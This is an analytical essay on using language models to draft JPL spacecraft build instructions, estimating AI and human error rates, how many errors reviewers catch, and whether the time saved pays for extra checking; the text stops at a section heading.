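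Newer models are far more capable, so this verdict on the models is out of date, but the point about supervision still applies. Graydon and Lehman argue that checking a model's output is a different task from writing the document, and that "we don't know how well humans do it". They want experiments on the whole system, including the people in it. Build instructions should be tested the same way, because the technician receives them only after the model, the authors and the reviewers have all worked on them.

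They would also compare the model with every reasonable alternative, not just with unaided people. If a model has absorbed useful patterns from past arguments, someone could write them down as a checklist. A fair test of AiBAT would compare it with an engineer filling in JPL's existing template by hand, and perhaps with ordinary software that copies part numbers into the blanks. If the ordinary software saves most of the time, the model's extra errors may not be worth accepting.

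Graydon and Lehman doubt that models can save much on a safety argument, because the hard part is the thinking and a model only does some of the typing. Their reasoning is weaker for build instructions, which involve much more copying.

Engineers may do some of their thinking while copying details from a drawing into the instructions. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good safety arguments because they struggle from those who produce them despite struggling. An engineer who works through the whole drawing to write the sensor step might notice that the drawing does not specify a cure, while someone only correcting a draft might miss this.

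Bloomfield thinks engineers should justify using AI for now, but expects that they may eventually have to justify not using it. This seems right for build instructions too. If a trial showed that AI drafts plus review let through fewer serious errors than JPL's current process, insisting on human-written instructions would put hardware at unnecessary risk.

### Repairing QA, whoever writes the draft

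One reply to the sceptics is that people wrote the procedures at Sunnyvale and Renton, and people failed to follow them. If inspectors sign without looking, human-written instructions are unsafe too, and banning AI drafts would not stop bolts from being left out. NASA's board recommended that Lockheed Martin ban signing without personal knowledge of the work, require a separate signature for each step of a repeated procedure, and have someone other than the operators approve redlines. It also called for adequate QA staffing, video cameras in the work area, and project office approval before anyone waived an inspection. These measures would help whether a person or a model drafted the instructions.

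This reply is correct, but it is a reason to repair QA before adopting AI drafts. If authors check AI drafts less closely than they would read the drawing when writing their own, an organisation that adopts AI drafts first will rely more heavily on its weakest check.

Defenders of sign-offs can also point out that accidents rarely follow them. The six people on the N-Prime operation had about 290 previous lifts between them. When investigators searched Boeing's records, they found 62 earlier cases in which workers had opened or removed a door plug, and all 62 had removal records. That suggests that people usually followed the rule, but the investigators were searching for paperwork, so they would have missed any opening that had none, including the one that led to the accident.

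A good safety record is also weak evidence that people are making the checks, because most work is right before anyone checks it. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 contains a serious error. A reviewer who signs 200 of them without reading any has an 82% chance of never approving a bad one, and will look as reliable as a careful colleague. If AI drafting raises the error rate to three in 100, that chance falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show why years of trouble-free sign-offs on human work would not establish that the same sign-offs are good enough for a less accurate author.

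Direct evidence that people are checking would be more informative. At Sunnyvale, the door log showed that the inspector arrived about three minutes before the lift. If JPL's application also logged when reviewers opened the instruction and the drawing, QA managers could look for people who signed a long instruction within a minute of opening it or never opened the drawing. Either would be a good reason to review the instruction again before anyone used it, though a clean log would prove little, because a reviewer can open a drawing without reading it.

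## How often models write false build instructions

How much work AI drafts leave for reviewers depends on how many contain a serious error. Most published tests measure something else, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the general quality of a document. Using such scores to calculate how many build instructions would be faulty requires a lot of caution.

### Fifty values in one instruction

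A build instruction contains many separate facts, such as item numbers, reference designators, torques and cure times. Suppose an instruction has 50 of these values, each has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 50 are right is (1 − p)^50, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^50

For JPL's 7,000 instructions a year, this gives:

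| Chance that each value is wrong | Instructions with at least one error | Faulty instructions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 340 |
| 1% | 39% | 2,800 |

If each instruction contains 50 values, a model that gets 99.9% of values right would still put an error in about one instruction in 20. To reduce that to one in 100, it could get only one value in 5,000 wrong. If each instruction contained 200 values, 99.9% accuracy would leave errors in about 18% of instructions.

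Errors often cluster, though. When one of the models in the satellite vibration study mislabelled a unit, it got several accelerations wrong at once. Suppose an instruction has 50 values and errors always affect them in blocks of five. A 1% chance of error in each of the ten blocks then makes about 10% of instructions faulty, instead of 39%. The average number of wrong values is the same, but they are in fewer instructions, and a reviewer is more likely to notice five wrong values than one.

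The table's 1% error rate is plausible for recent models. In the vibration study, the worst set of extracted facts had about one false fact in 110, while the best had none. But a list of 224 facts is too short to show whether a model with a perfect score has an error rate of 0.1% or 0.001%. At JPL, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 340 faulty instructions a year, and 0.001% would mean three or four.

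### Aerospace questions answered from memory

*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,480 multiple-choice questions about aircraft assembly, aerospace materials and structural steel. A Gemini model wrote the questions from textbooks and industry guidelines, and experts reviewed a sample of about 300. Each question had six options, and any number of them could be right. The models answered without the source text, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one.

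The best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 50.75% of the questions fully right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 49.37% and GPT-4o 44%. These models are from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

The strict scoring turns a modest error rate per option into a high one per question, just as a small error rate per value produces many faulty instructions when there are 50 values. A model that judges each of the six options separately and is right 89% of the time will get all six right on only about half the questions (0.89^6 ≈ 0.5). So even for those models, the results don't mean that half of what they wrote about aerospace was false.

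The models were also working from memory, whereas a drafting system would have the easier task of copying most values from the drawing. Liu and colleagues asked for two hard questions and two medium ones for every easy one, and the same models would have scored higher on an easier set. The few values in a build instruction that are difficult to copy may be difficult for reasons that an exam doesn't test, such as a smudged note or two parts with nearly identical numbers.

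A high exam score can also overstate how well a model writes build instructions. A multiple-choice question identifies the decision to be made, but a model working from a drawing has to notice what was left off it. A model could answer every question about adhesives correctly and still omit the curing step from a draft.

The test is more useful for suggesting where a model should not fill gaps from memory. Gemini got 52.66% of the assembly questions right but only 42.92% of those on materials. Liu and colleagues also scored the answers by giving one point for each right option and subtracting three for each wrong one. On materials, two of the models averaged below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. An invented adhesive or coating therefore seems a greater worry than an invented assembly technique, at least with models of that generation.

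### Documents that look right

Writing systems engineering documents is closer to writing build instructions than answering exam questions is, because the model has to write the text itself. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), Topcu, Husain and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Claude write parts of the planning documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle. The US Defense Acquisition University created Bulldog for teaching, so the team could compare the models' text with documents written by human experts.

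The team used 52 prompts, each in three versions, and scored the answers with MAUVE, a program that rates how similar two bodies of text are from 0 to 1. With the first two versions, no model scored above 0.0003. The third version mainly added a length limit for each answer, and scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99.

Two researchers then read the highest-scoring set, which Claude had written, and a third combined their findings. The researchers found three kinds of failure in it, even though it was almost indistinguishable from the experts' text by the program's measure.

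One problem was setting detailed requirements too early. When asked for a brief statement about the environment, Claude wrote a requirement to work between −20 and +60 °C and in sandstorms, without any analysis to support the numbers. The experts' document only required compliance with environmental law. Claude wrote premature requirements in over half of its answers to 35 similar questions.

Claude also produced unsupported numbers. It put the cost of one vehicle at up to $383 million, more than 600 times the $0.6 million in the experts' document. It then put the cost of buying and running the whole fleet at no more than $25 million, far less than its figure for one vehicle. In other answers it added specifications nobody had asked for, such as an arbitrary number of hours the vehicle had to run without resupply.

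The prompts asked for costs but contained no cost data. Similarly, a build instruction template may have a blank for a cure temperature that the drawing doesn't give. A wrong temperature is harder to notice than a $383 million price for a robot, because 60 °C looks reasonable even when the adhesive needs 80 °C.

Topcu and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, and they note that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. Their more lasting finding is that a similarity score is weak evidence that the content is right. The same problem affects some tests of assembly instructions. According to D'Souza and colleagues, one group scored its generated instructions with BLEU and METEOR, which compare the wording with a reference text. If the reference is "Tighten the four M4 hex bolts to 2.5 Nm", a draft with 25 Nm instead still matches eight of the nine words.

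### Tests on assembly instructions

In *Automatic Creation of Assembly Instructions by Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Herbort, Green and Hinrichsen (2025) had GPT-4o write instructions for a pneumatic assembly made of standard components. They used retrieval, in which software searches stored documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. They tried 16 combinations of prompts and input data. For each combination, they separately scored the assembly steps, the notes on tools and the quality checks from 1 to 4 on six criteria, including completeness, correct sequence and freedom from errors.

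The best combination averaged 3.3. The type of parts list made the most difference. A structured list organised for assembly averaged 2.9, compared with 2.4 for a plain list of quantities. Telling the model which tool went with which component raised the average from 2.5 to 2.8. These results fit the case for grounding, but the evidence is weak because the team ran each combination only once. An earlier study of the same assembly with older models got its best result from the plain list.

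An average mark is also a poor guide to safety. Only one of the six criteria measured errors, so an instruction with the lowest mark for errors and full marks on the other five would average 3.5, higher than the best result in the study. Herbort and colleagues concluded that an employee would need to review and refine every instruction.

Jonek, Gerlach and Manns ran a larger test, using a ChatGPT-based retrieval system to write instructions from an assembly design. D'Souza and colleagues report that the group checked the instructions for 50 simulated variants of a design for the right component order, operation and position, but D'Souza and colleagues don't give the scores. Testing 50 variants gives a better estimate of the error rate than testing one assembly, but even if all 50 had been right, the true share of faulty instructions could still have been almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

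The scoring also left out the values that matter most in many build instructions. D'Souza and colleagues propose a public benchmark that would cover torques and materials as well as assembly order, compare models' instructions with experts', and count each unsupported fact. That count would be a much closer measure of p in the formula above than an average mark is.

Some models add false steps. Holvoet, van Bekkum and de Vries (2025), in *An Approach to Automated Instruction Generation with Grounding Using LLMs and RAG*, used a compressed 13-billion-parameter model to turn informal text about assembling a small robot into short steps. The model wrote the correct steps but kept adding more until it reached its length limit. The extra steps were relevant to the job, but they were wrong and had no basis in the input. Including an example in the prompt helped a lot, but adding more examples,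 shortening the limit and making the output less random did not help much.

Current models are much better at stopping, so this particular fault has probably disappeared too. But extra steps are still worth testing for, because a check on part numbers can easily miss them. A draft that bonds PRT1 and PRT2 correctly and then has the technician wipe them with solvent before the adhesive cures might contain no wrong part number. In Holvoet and colleagues' system, software also looks up the closest known action for each step and adds that action's tools and warnings. An invented step would presumably get real tools and warnings too, which would make it look more trustworthy.

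### Which errors could cause harm

None of these averages distinguishes a wrong torque from a clumsy sentence. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model gets 2% of values wrong, but only one error in 50 could damage hardware or injure someone. Another gets 0.5% wrong, but half of its errors are dangerous. Over the same number of values, the first model makes four times as many errors, but the second makes about six times as many dangerous ones. A team should therefore not choose a drafting model on accuracy alone.

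In the sensor job, perhaps five of the 50 values could do serious damage if they were wrong, such as the adhesive's item number and the cure temperature. If the model gets 0.1% of values wrong, about 35 of JPL's 7,000 instructions a year would contain a dangerous error, compared with the 340 that would contain an error of any kind. If it gets 1% wrong, about 340 would contain a dangerous error. These estimates assume that the model is as accurate on dangerous values as on harmless ones, which may be optimistic because document numbers in a header follow a pattern, while the material for a particular joint is an arbitrary fact.

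AiBAT graded severity in its small test but generally counted omissions as minor. A better scheme would base severity on what could happen if a technician followed the draft exactly as written.

Ruling out rare dangerous errors takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one instruction in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a team would need to check about 3,000 instructions and find none. JPL writes that many in about five months, so it could run this test for routine work. The test would be much harder to run for propellant procedures, which are rarer and more dangerous.

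### One worker in five

A survey from October 2026 suggests that errors in AI-written procedures are already reaching workers in other industries. TRADESAFE, a US company that sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 20% of them said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-generated safety document. The most common outcome was a near miss, which 11% reported. Another 7% reported a minor injury and 3% a serious one, while 6% had seen a failed inspection and 5% damage to equipment or property. These add up to 32%, so some workers must have reported more than one kind.

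EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 36% of workers had come across a faulty AI-generated safety document. The faults were outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information and missing steps. Omissions therefore seem to be a problem in practice as well as in theory.

The survey counted people, not documents, so the 20% is not an error rate. A respondent who had seen one bad procedure and a thousand good ones counted the same as one who had seen only bad ones, and ten colleagues could all have reported the same accident. Respondents also judged for themselves whether AI had written the document and whether the error had led to the outcome. Only 31% of frontline workers said they could see how their employer produced its safety documents, so some of them may have been guessing.

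It is also unclear which respondents these percentages refer to. Of the 399 who knew how their safety documents were produced, 51%, or about 200, said their organisation used generative AI to help write them. If the 36% refers to all 514 respondents, about 185 had seen a faulty AI-generated document, nearly as many as knew that their employer used AI. That would mean either that faulty documents are very common in those workplaces or that many of the reports came from people who were unsure whether AI had written the document. The 36% could also refer to a smaller group.

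The survey also can't show how many errors the models originally made, because the faulty documents were a mixture of reviewed and unreviewed ones. Overall, 49% of respondents said that someone independently reviewed AI-written documents before use, ranging from 74% of company leaders to 23% of safety professionals. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in drawing attention to safety problems.

Still, it's hard to believe that all of these reports are mistaken. They are reasonable evidence that some faulty AI-written procedures reach the people who use them, and that a few may have contributed to injuries. They don't show whether the same workplaces had fewer problems when people wrote the documents, because Tilo reports no equivalent figure for human-written ones.

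### How often people get it wrong

The other tests don't measure human performance either. Liu and colleagues don't report how engineers would do on their questions without a textbook, and quite possibly many would get fewer than half fully right. Herbort and colleagues treated a mark of 4 as the goal but didn't mark any instructions written by a person. Topcu and colleagues used the experts' documents as the correct answer, so their study could not find human errors.

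The AiBAT team considered authoring errors unlikely but gave no figure. NASA's presentation on testing uses one in 1,000 as a starting point for estimates, not as a measurement of people writing build instructions. If people got one value in 1,000 wrong, about 5% of hand-written drafts with 50 values would contain an error before review. A model with the same error rate would be no worse, and one with a rate of 0.01% would be clearly better.

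Some evidence shows what kinds of problems human authors cause. *Enhancing Process Planning in the Automotive Industry* (2026) describes non-standardised, human-written assembly descriptions as a long-standing obstacle for car makers. Inconsistent wording isn't necessarily wrong, though the Vega failure shows that an ambiguous procedure can be dangerous. D'Souza and colleagues also point out that hand-written manuals easily become inconsistent across related products or outdated when the design changes. Software that takes its facts from the current design should make fewer of these errors, so a fair comparison with human authors has to count outdated values as well as invented ones.

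JPL may already have some of the data it needs to estimate the human error rate. Its build-instruction application logs changes, so it might be possible to compare authors' first submitted drafts with the versions reviewers approved and count each corrected value as a human error. Someone would have to separate real corrections from changes in wording, and the count would be too low because it would leave out errors that reviewers missed. Redlines could reveal some of those errors, but they also include changes made for other reasons.

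A more reliable study would have independent experts check a random sample of first drafts, some written by people and some by the model, without knowing which were which. If one human draft in 100 and three AI drafts in 100 contained a serious error, the study would need roughly 800 drafts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per draft, checking them would take about 1,600 hours of expert time. This is a lot for an experiment, but small compared with the tens of thousands of hours that JPL may spend writing build instructions every year.

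## How many errors human reviewers catch

The AiBAT paper does not report what share of errors JPL's reviewers catch. The closest measurements come from medicine, where doctors check and sign documents drafted by software. The doctors caught anywhere from about a third of the errors to more than nine in ten. Much of the difference seems to depend on what they could compare the draft with and whether they expected to find errors.

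### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the review of an AI-drafted instruction. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct each error adequately.

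Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth, which only five physicians caught, gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

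Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 failed to correct the error in each one, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a reviewer checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers at JPL could become even less vigilant, because far fewer than four in 18 of their drafts should contain a serious error.

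In other ways the physicians had a harder task than a QA reviewer. They had no document to check the draft against, so they had to recognise the signs of ketoacidosis themselves. This is closer to noticing that a bonding step has no cure when the drawing doesn't mention one than to comparing "item 7" in a draft with "item 5" on a drawing. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same signs when writing their own replies. The detection rate of one third is a fair warning about errors that take judgement to spot, but reviewers probably catch a larger share of copying errors.

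### Two reviews of dictated notes

Other evidence is more favourable to review. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that two human reviews reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The result is cited in *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare.

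Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes from two American health systems. Software turned each physician's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | Errors of any kind |
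|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of the rest, leaving 21. If the physicians had also removed 91% of the errors that reached them, about four would have remained.

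Some physicians clearly did not read closely, though the remaining errors may also have been harder to find. Transcriptionists leave a blank for the physician to fill in wherever they can't make out a word, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these blanks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A flagged blank in a build instruction is therefore safe only if someone fills it, and JPL's software could block signatures while any blank remains.

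The transcriptionists could check the text against the recording, much as a QA reviewer compares each value with the drawing. But some of the errors they had to correct were obvious. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" had become "neck veins are evaluated". Language models rarely write such nonsense. A better parallel is an error in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to be taken every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and the omission remained after both reviews, presumably because the sentence still looked like a normal prescription.

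### Looking for errors, and rarely finding one

Reviewers catch most errors when they are asked to look for them and there are many to find. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) describes a test using 200 radiology reports with planted errors, including omissions, insertions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones 80.0%. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that in routine work, even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they double-read reports. Senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average.

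QA staff also check for errors, but they may not find many. Suppose a reviewer reads five instructions a day. If three in 100 contain a serious error, the reviewer will see one about every seven working days. If one in 1,000 does, the reviewer will see one about every 200 working days, or most of a year. Staying alert is hard after months without an error. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overestimate the share of errors that equally skilled reviewers catch in routine work.

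Small errors are also harder to notice than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that an AI system had given to teaching videos. They detected 29% of the planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. With part numbers, a larger error is no easier to notice, because a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one no matter which part it refers to.

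### How a wrong suggestion changes an expert's answer

Reviewers of AI drafts see the model's answer before they have worked out their own, which can sway their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

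Training people about AI may not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which some physicians could consult a model that gave error-free advice and others could consult one whose advice contained errors. Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* gives a diagnostic score of 84.9% for the first group and about 14 percentage points less for the second. Patel attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors.

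Both experiments tested judgements that people could not settle on the spot by checking a document. A QA reviewer can check an item number against the drawing in seconds, which should help, since people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 2026). The same review finds that explanations from the AI don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A drafting system should therefore link each value to the drawing note it came from, which makes checking quicker, rather than explain why item 7 is a suitable adhesive.

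The drawing helps only if the reviewer looks at it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how trusting a draft too much affects a reviewer, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. People may respond less mechanically, but a QA reviewer who believes the drafting model is nearly always right has the same reason to skip the drawing.

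### Why omissions are hard to see

A wrong item number gives the reviewer something to look up, but a missing cure step leaves no text to question.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI reviewers catch added, altered and missing facts in clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the reviewers ranked the flawed note below the good one 79% to 94% of the time. When it was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. Rewording the question didn't help much.

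This worked badly when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. A build instruction could have the same problem if it lists a curing oven among the tools but no step tells the technician to use it. A reviewer who remembers the oven from the list may assume that a step covers the cure.

It is less clear that people find omissions harder to catch than other plausible errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors. In Zhou and colleagues' data, physicians removed 24% of the missing-word errors and 32% of the other errors that transcriptionists had left, a modest difference.

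People miss many omissions even with the source open. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original medical documents. Without help, they found 50.4% of the important omissions and took about 11 minutes per review. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because GPT-5 decided which omissions were important, and even clinicians don't always agree on that.

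In other reviews, software flagged passages that the summary seemed to have left out. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%, which could be chance in such a small study, and the time per review did not change. Between them, the clinicians and the software found 79.0%. The clinicians found roughly half of the omissions that the software missed, about the same share as they found without it. This suggests that the software and the clinicians missed different things, which is useful in a second check. But the 79.0% includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinicians may have ignored.

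These studies support only a rough guess for trained QA staff who have a drawing. Reviewers who compare every value with the drawing might catch 80% to 90% of miscopied values, as the transcriptionists and radiologists did. They seem more likely to catch a third to a half of missing steps that the drawing doesn't mention. If 70% of the errors are miscopied values and reviewers catch 85% of those and 40% of the rest, they will catch about 70% overall.

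### What a second review adds

How much JPL's second review adds depends on whether it can find what the first missed.

Suppose a draft contains one serious error on average, and any one reviewer would catch 70% of such errors. The first review then leaves an average of 0.3 errors. If reviewers miss errors independently of one another, the second review leaves 30% of those, or 0.09, and k reviews leave 0.3^k.

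Now suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the drawing itself is wrong, as it was on Genesis. A single review can still catch 70% of all errors, but only if it catches 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5% of the visible ones. It then leaves 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 visible errors and 0.2 invisible ones, which is 0.3 as before. The second review reduces the visible errors to 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.0125 but does nothing about the invisible ones, so 0.2125 errors remain. After k reviews, the number is

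0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^k

which never falls below 0.2.

The table also gives the number of escapes a year if three in 100 of JPL's 7,000 instructions, or 210, start with a serious error. This is the same invented rate as before.

| Reviews | Errors left if all are visible | Escapes a year | Errors left if 20% are invisible | Escapes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 63 | 0.30 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 19 | 0.2125 | 45 |
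| 3 | 0.027 | 6 | 0.202 | 42 |

The two cases look identical after one review, so JPL could measure a single reviewer's detection rate perfectly and still not know whether a second review would prevent 44 escapes a year or 18.

The 20% is an assumption, but Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar pattern among AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People might have found some of them, but more AI reviewers of the same kind probably wouldn't have.

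In the invisible-error case, the second review catches only 29% of the errors that reach it. By coincidence, the physicians in Zhou's study also removed 29% of all the errors that remained after the transcriptionists had finished. The physicians' low rate could be due to blind spots they shared with the transcriptionists or to skimming, and the unfilled blanks suggest that skimming was at least part of the cause.

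A second reviewer may also make both people less careful. If each catches only 45% of errors because they count on the other, the two reviews together miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), no better than one careful review. Before the N-Prime accident, people signed off without checking at all.

Lijo's model of checking shows why a second reviewer should do something different from the first. In the model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding the error in six minutes and a 91% chance in twelve. Two independent six-minute reviews have the same 91% chance as one twelve-minute review. A second reviewer is therefore useful mainly for finding errors that the first would never find.

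The invisible-error formula leads to the same conclusion. If better training raised detection of visible errors from 87.5% to 95%, two reviews would still leave 0.202 errors. If a different kind of check made half of the invisible errors visible, two reviews would leave 0.114.

### Making reviews more independent

The simplest change is for reviewers to start from the drawing and tick off each fact in the draft, which will reveal both miscopied and missing values. This method helped Fox's AI reviewers and should suit people too. A reviewer who reads the draft first and opens the drawing only when something looks odd will miss errors that look normal. The two JPL reviewers could also use different sources. If the author's colleague works from the drawing and QA works from NASA's adhesives standard and a list of past problems, a gap in the drawing won't mislead both.

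Reviewers would be less prone to automation bias if they didn't see the draft at first. A reviewer could start by filling in a short form with the adhesive, cure time, cure temperature and required warnings, which software would then compare with the draft. This is similar to QA listing the inspection points before reading a draft. The mammogram experiment didn't test this, but its results are a good reason to try it, since a reviewer can't be swayed by an answer they haven't seen. Doing this for all 50 values in an instruction would mean rewriting it, so it makes sense only for the few where an error could do serious damage. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's comments until the end.

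JPL could measure detection by planting known errors in drafts. Comparing the errors that two reviewers find isn't enough, because both may miss the same ones. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 20 errors, and each reviewer finds 14, with 12 in common. Together they have found 16. A standard estimate of the total is 14 × 14 / 12, or about 16, which suggests they have found everything, but both have missed the same four errors. With planted errors, the organiser knows the true total. The test also gives reviewers a reason to expect errors, which may keep them alert when real ones are rare.

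Estimating the rate at which reviewers catch errors would take a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 79%. If they catch all of 20, they could still be missing up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted errors should include omissions and misplaced values as well as wrong numbers, though the test will still leave out any kind of error that nobody thought to plant. The planted errors should go into copies that JPL's software can't release, because a forgotten one could damage real hardware.

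Routine records can supplement these tests. O'Kane and colleagues recommend logging the errors that survive review, and JPL could do this whenever a technician's redline corrects a mistake in a signed instruction. Edit counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that physicians left 14.9% of AI-drafted notes unedited. Leaving a note unedited isn't necessarily careless, since the physicians who rated a sample of the notes had no concerns about 68% of them. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If one JPL reviewer almost never changes anything while colleagues with similar work often do, QA managers should find out why.

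Testing the hardware is the most independent check, because it doesn't rely on anyone reading the instruction correctly. A thermal test could reveal the wrong adhesive under PRT1 even if the author, both reviewers and the technician believed item 7 was right. It would not reveal a missing serial number, though. For lifting or propellant work, a test of the finished hardware comes too late.

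## Whether the time saved pays for more expert checking

Comparing every value in a draft with the drawing takes expert time. Nuernberger and colleagues suggest that faster drafting with AiBAT would "potentially" leave subject-matter experts more time for review. That depends on whether the tool still saves time after engineers check and correct its drafts, and on whether the saved hours go to review.

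### Net time saved

The net time an AI draft saves is

N = M − (R + V + F)

where M is the time to write the draft by hand, R the time to run the tool, V the time to verify its draft and F the time to fix the errors. R is tiny for AiBAT, at about three and a half minutes per drawing. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on V and F, which the JPL team did not measure.

Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write by hand the part of an instruction that AiBAT drafts, and each bad substep in the draft takes 15 minutes to fix. The times are invented. The draft has 18 substeps, about as many as in JPL's test. The table uses pass rates of 74%, as in the test of step writing alone, and 30%, close to the earlier rough estimate for the whole system.

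| Time to check each substep | Substeps that pass | Checking | Fixing | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 74% | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 10 minutes | 74% | 3.0 hours | 1.2 hours | −0.2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 30% | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | −0.7 hours |
| No check | Unknown | 0 | 0 | 3.9 hours |

An engineer saves the most time by not checking the instructions at all, so a manager who looks only at hours could mistake the model for a very good tool. JPL would need to track errors as well as time.

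### What $1.25 million would buy

Nuernberger and colleagues estimate that JPL could save $1.25 million a year, or about $179 per instruction, if it used AiBAT for all 7,000 of its build instructions. At September 2024 prices for GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, the model would cost 3.9 cents for each note it parsed and 2.4 cents for each step it wrote. An instruction with 20 notes and 10 steps would cost about $1, or about $7,000 a year for all of them. Even a model ten times as expensive would use up only a small part of the saving.

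Assuming an expert's time costs $120 an hour, $179 buys about an hour and a half, which is 7% of the time spent on a draft that takes 20 hours, or 15% for one that takes 10. A saving of that size seems plausible, but the team doesn't show how it calculated the $1.25 million, so it is unclear whether the figure already allows for checking and fixing the drafts.

The 10-to-20-hour estimate also covers only electronic fabrication for Europa Clipper. If instructions elsewhere at JPL take three hours, saving an hour and a half on each would require halving the work. AiBAT relies on templates, which the team says most kinds of build instruction at JPL don't have. So extending the tool to all 7,000 instructions would take more development, which the estimate doesn't seem to include.

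JPL also can't spend the money on review and still count it as a saving. At $120 an hour, $1.25 million pays for about 10,400 hours, or roughly six full-time people. If all the hours went to review, JPL's costs would stay the same and the benefit would have to come from fewer escapes. If AI drafts contained more errors than human ones, some of the extra review would only return escapes to their previous level.

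### A nuclear safety chapter in half the time

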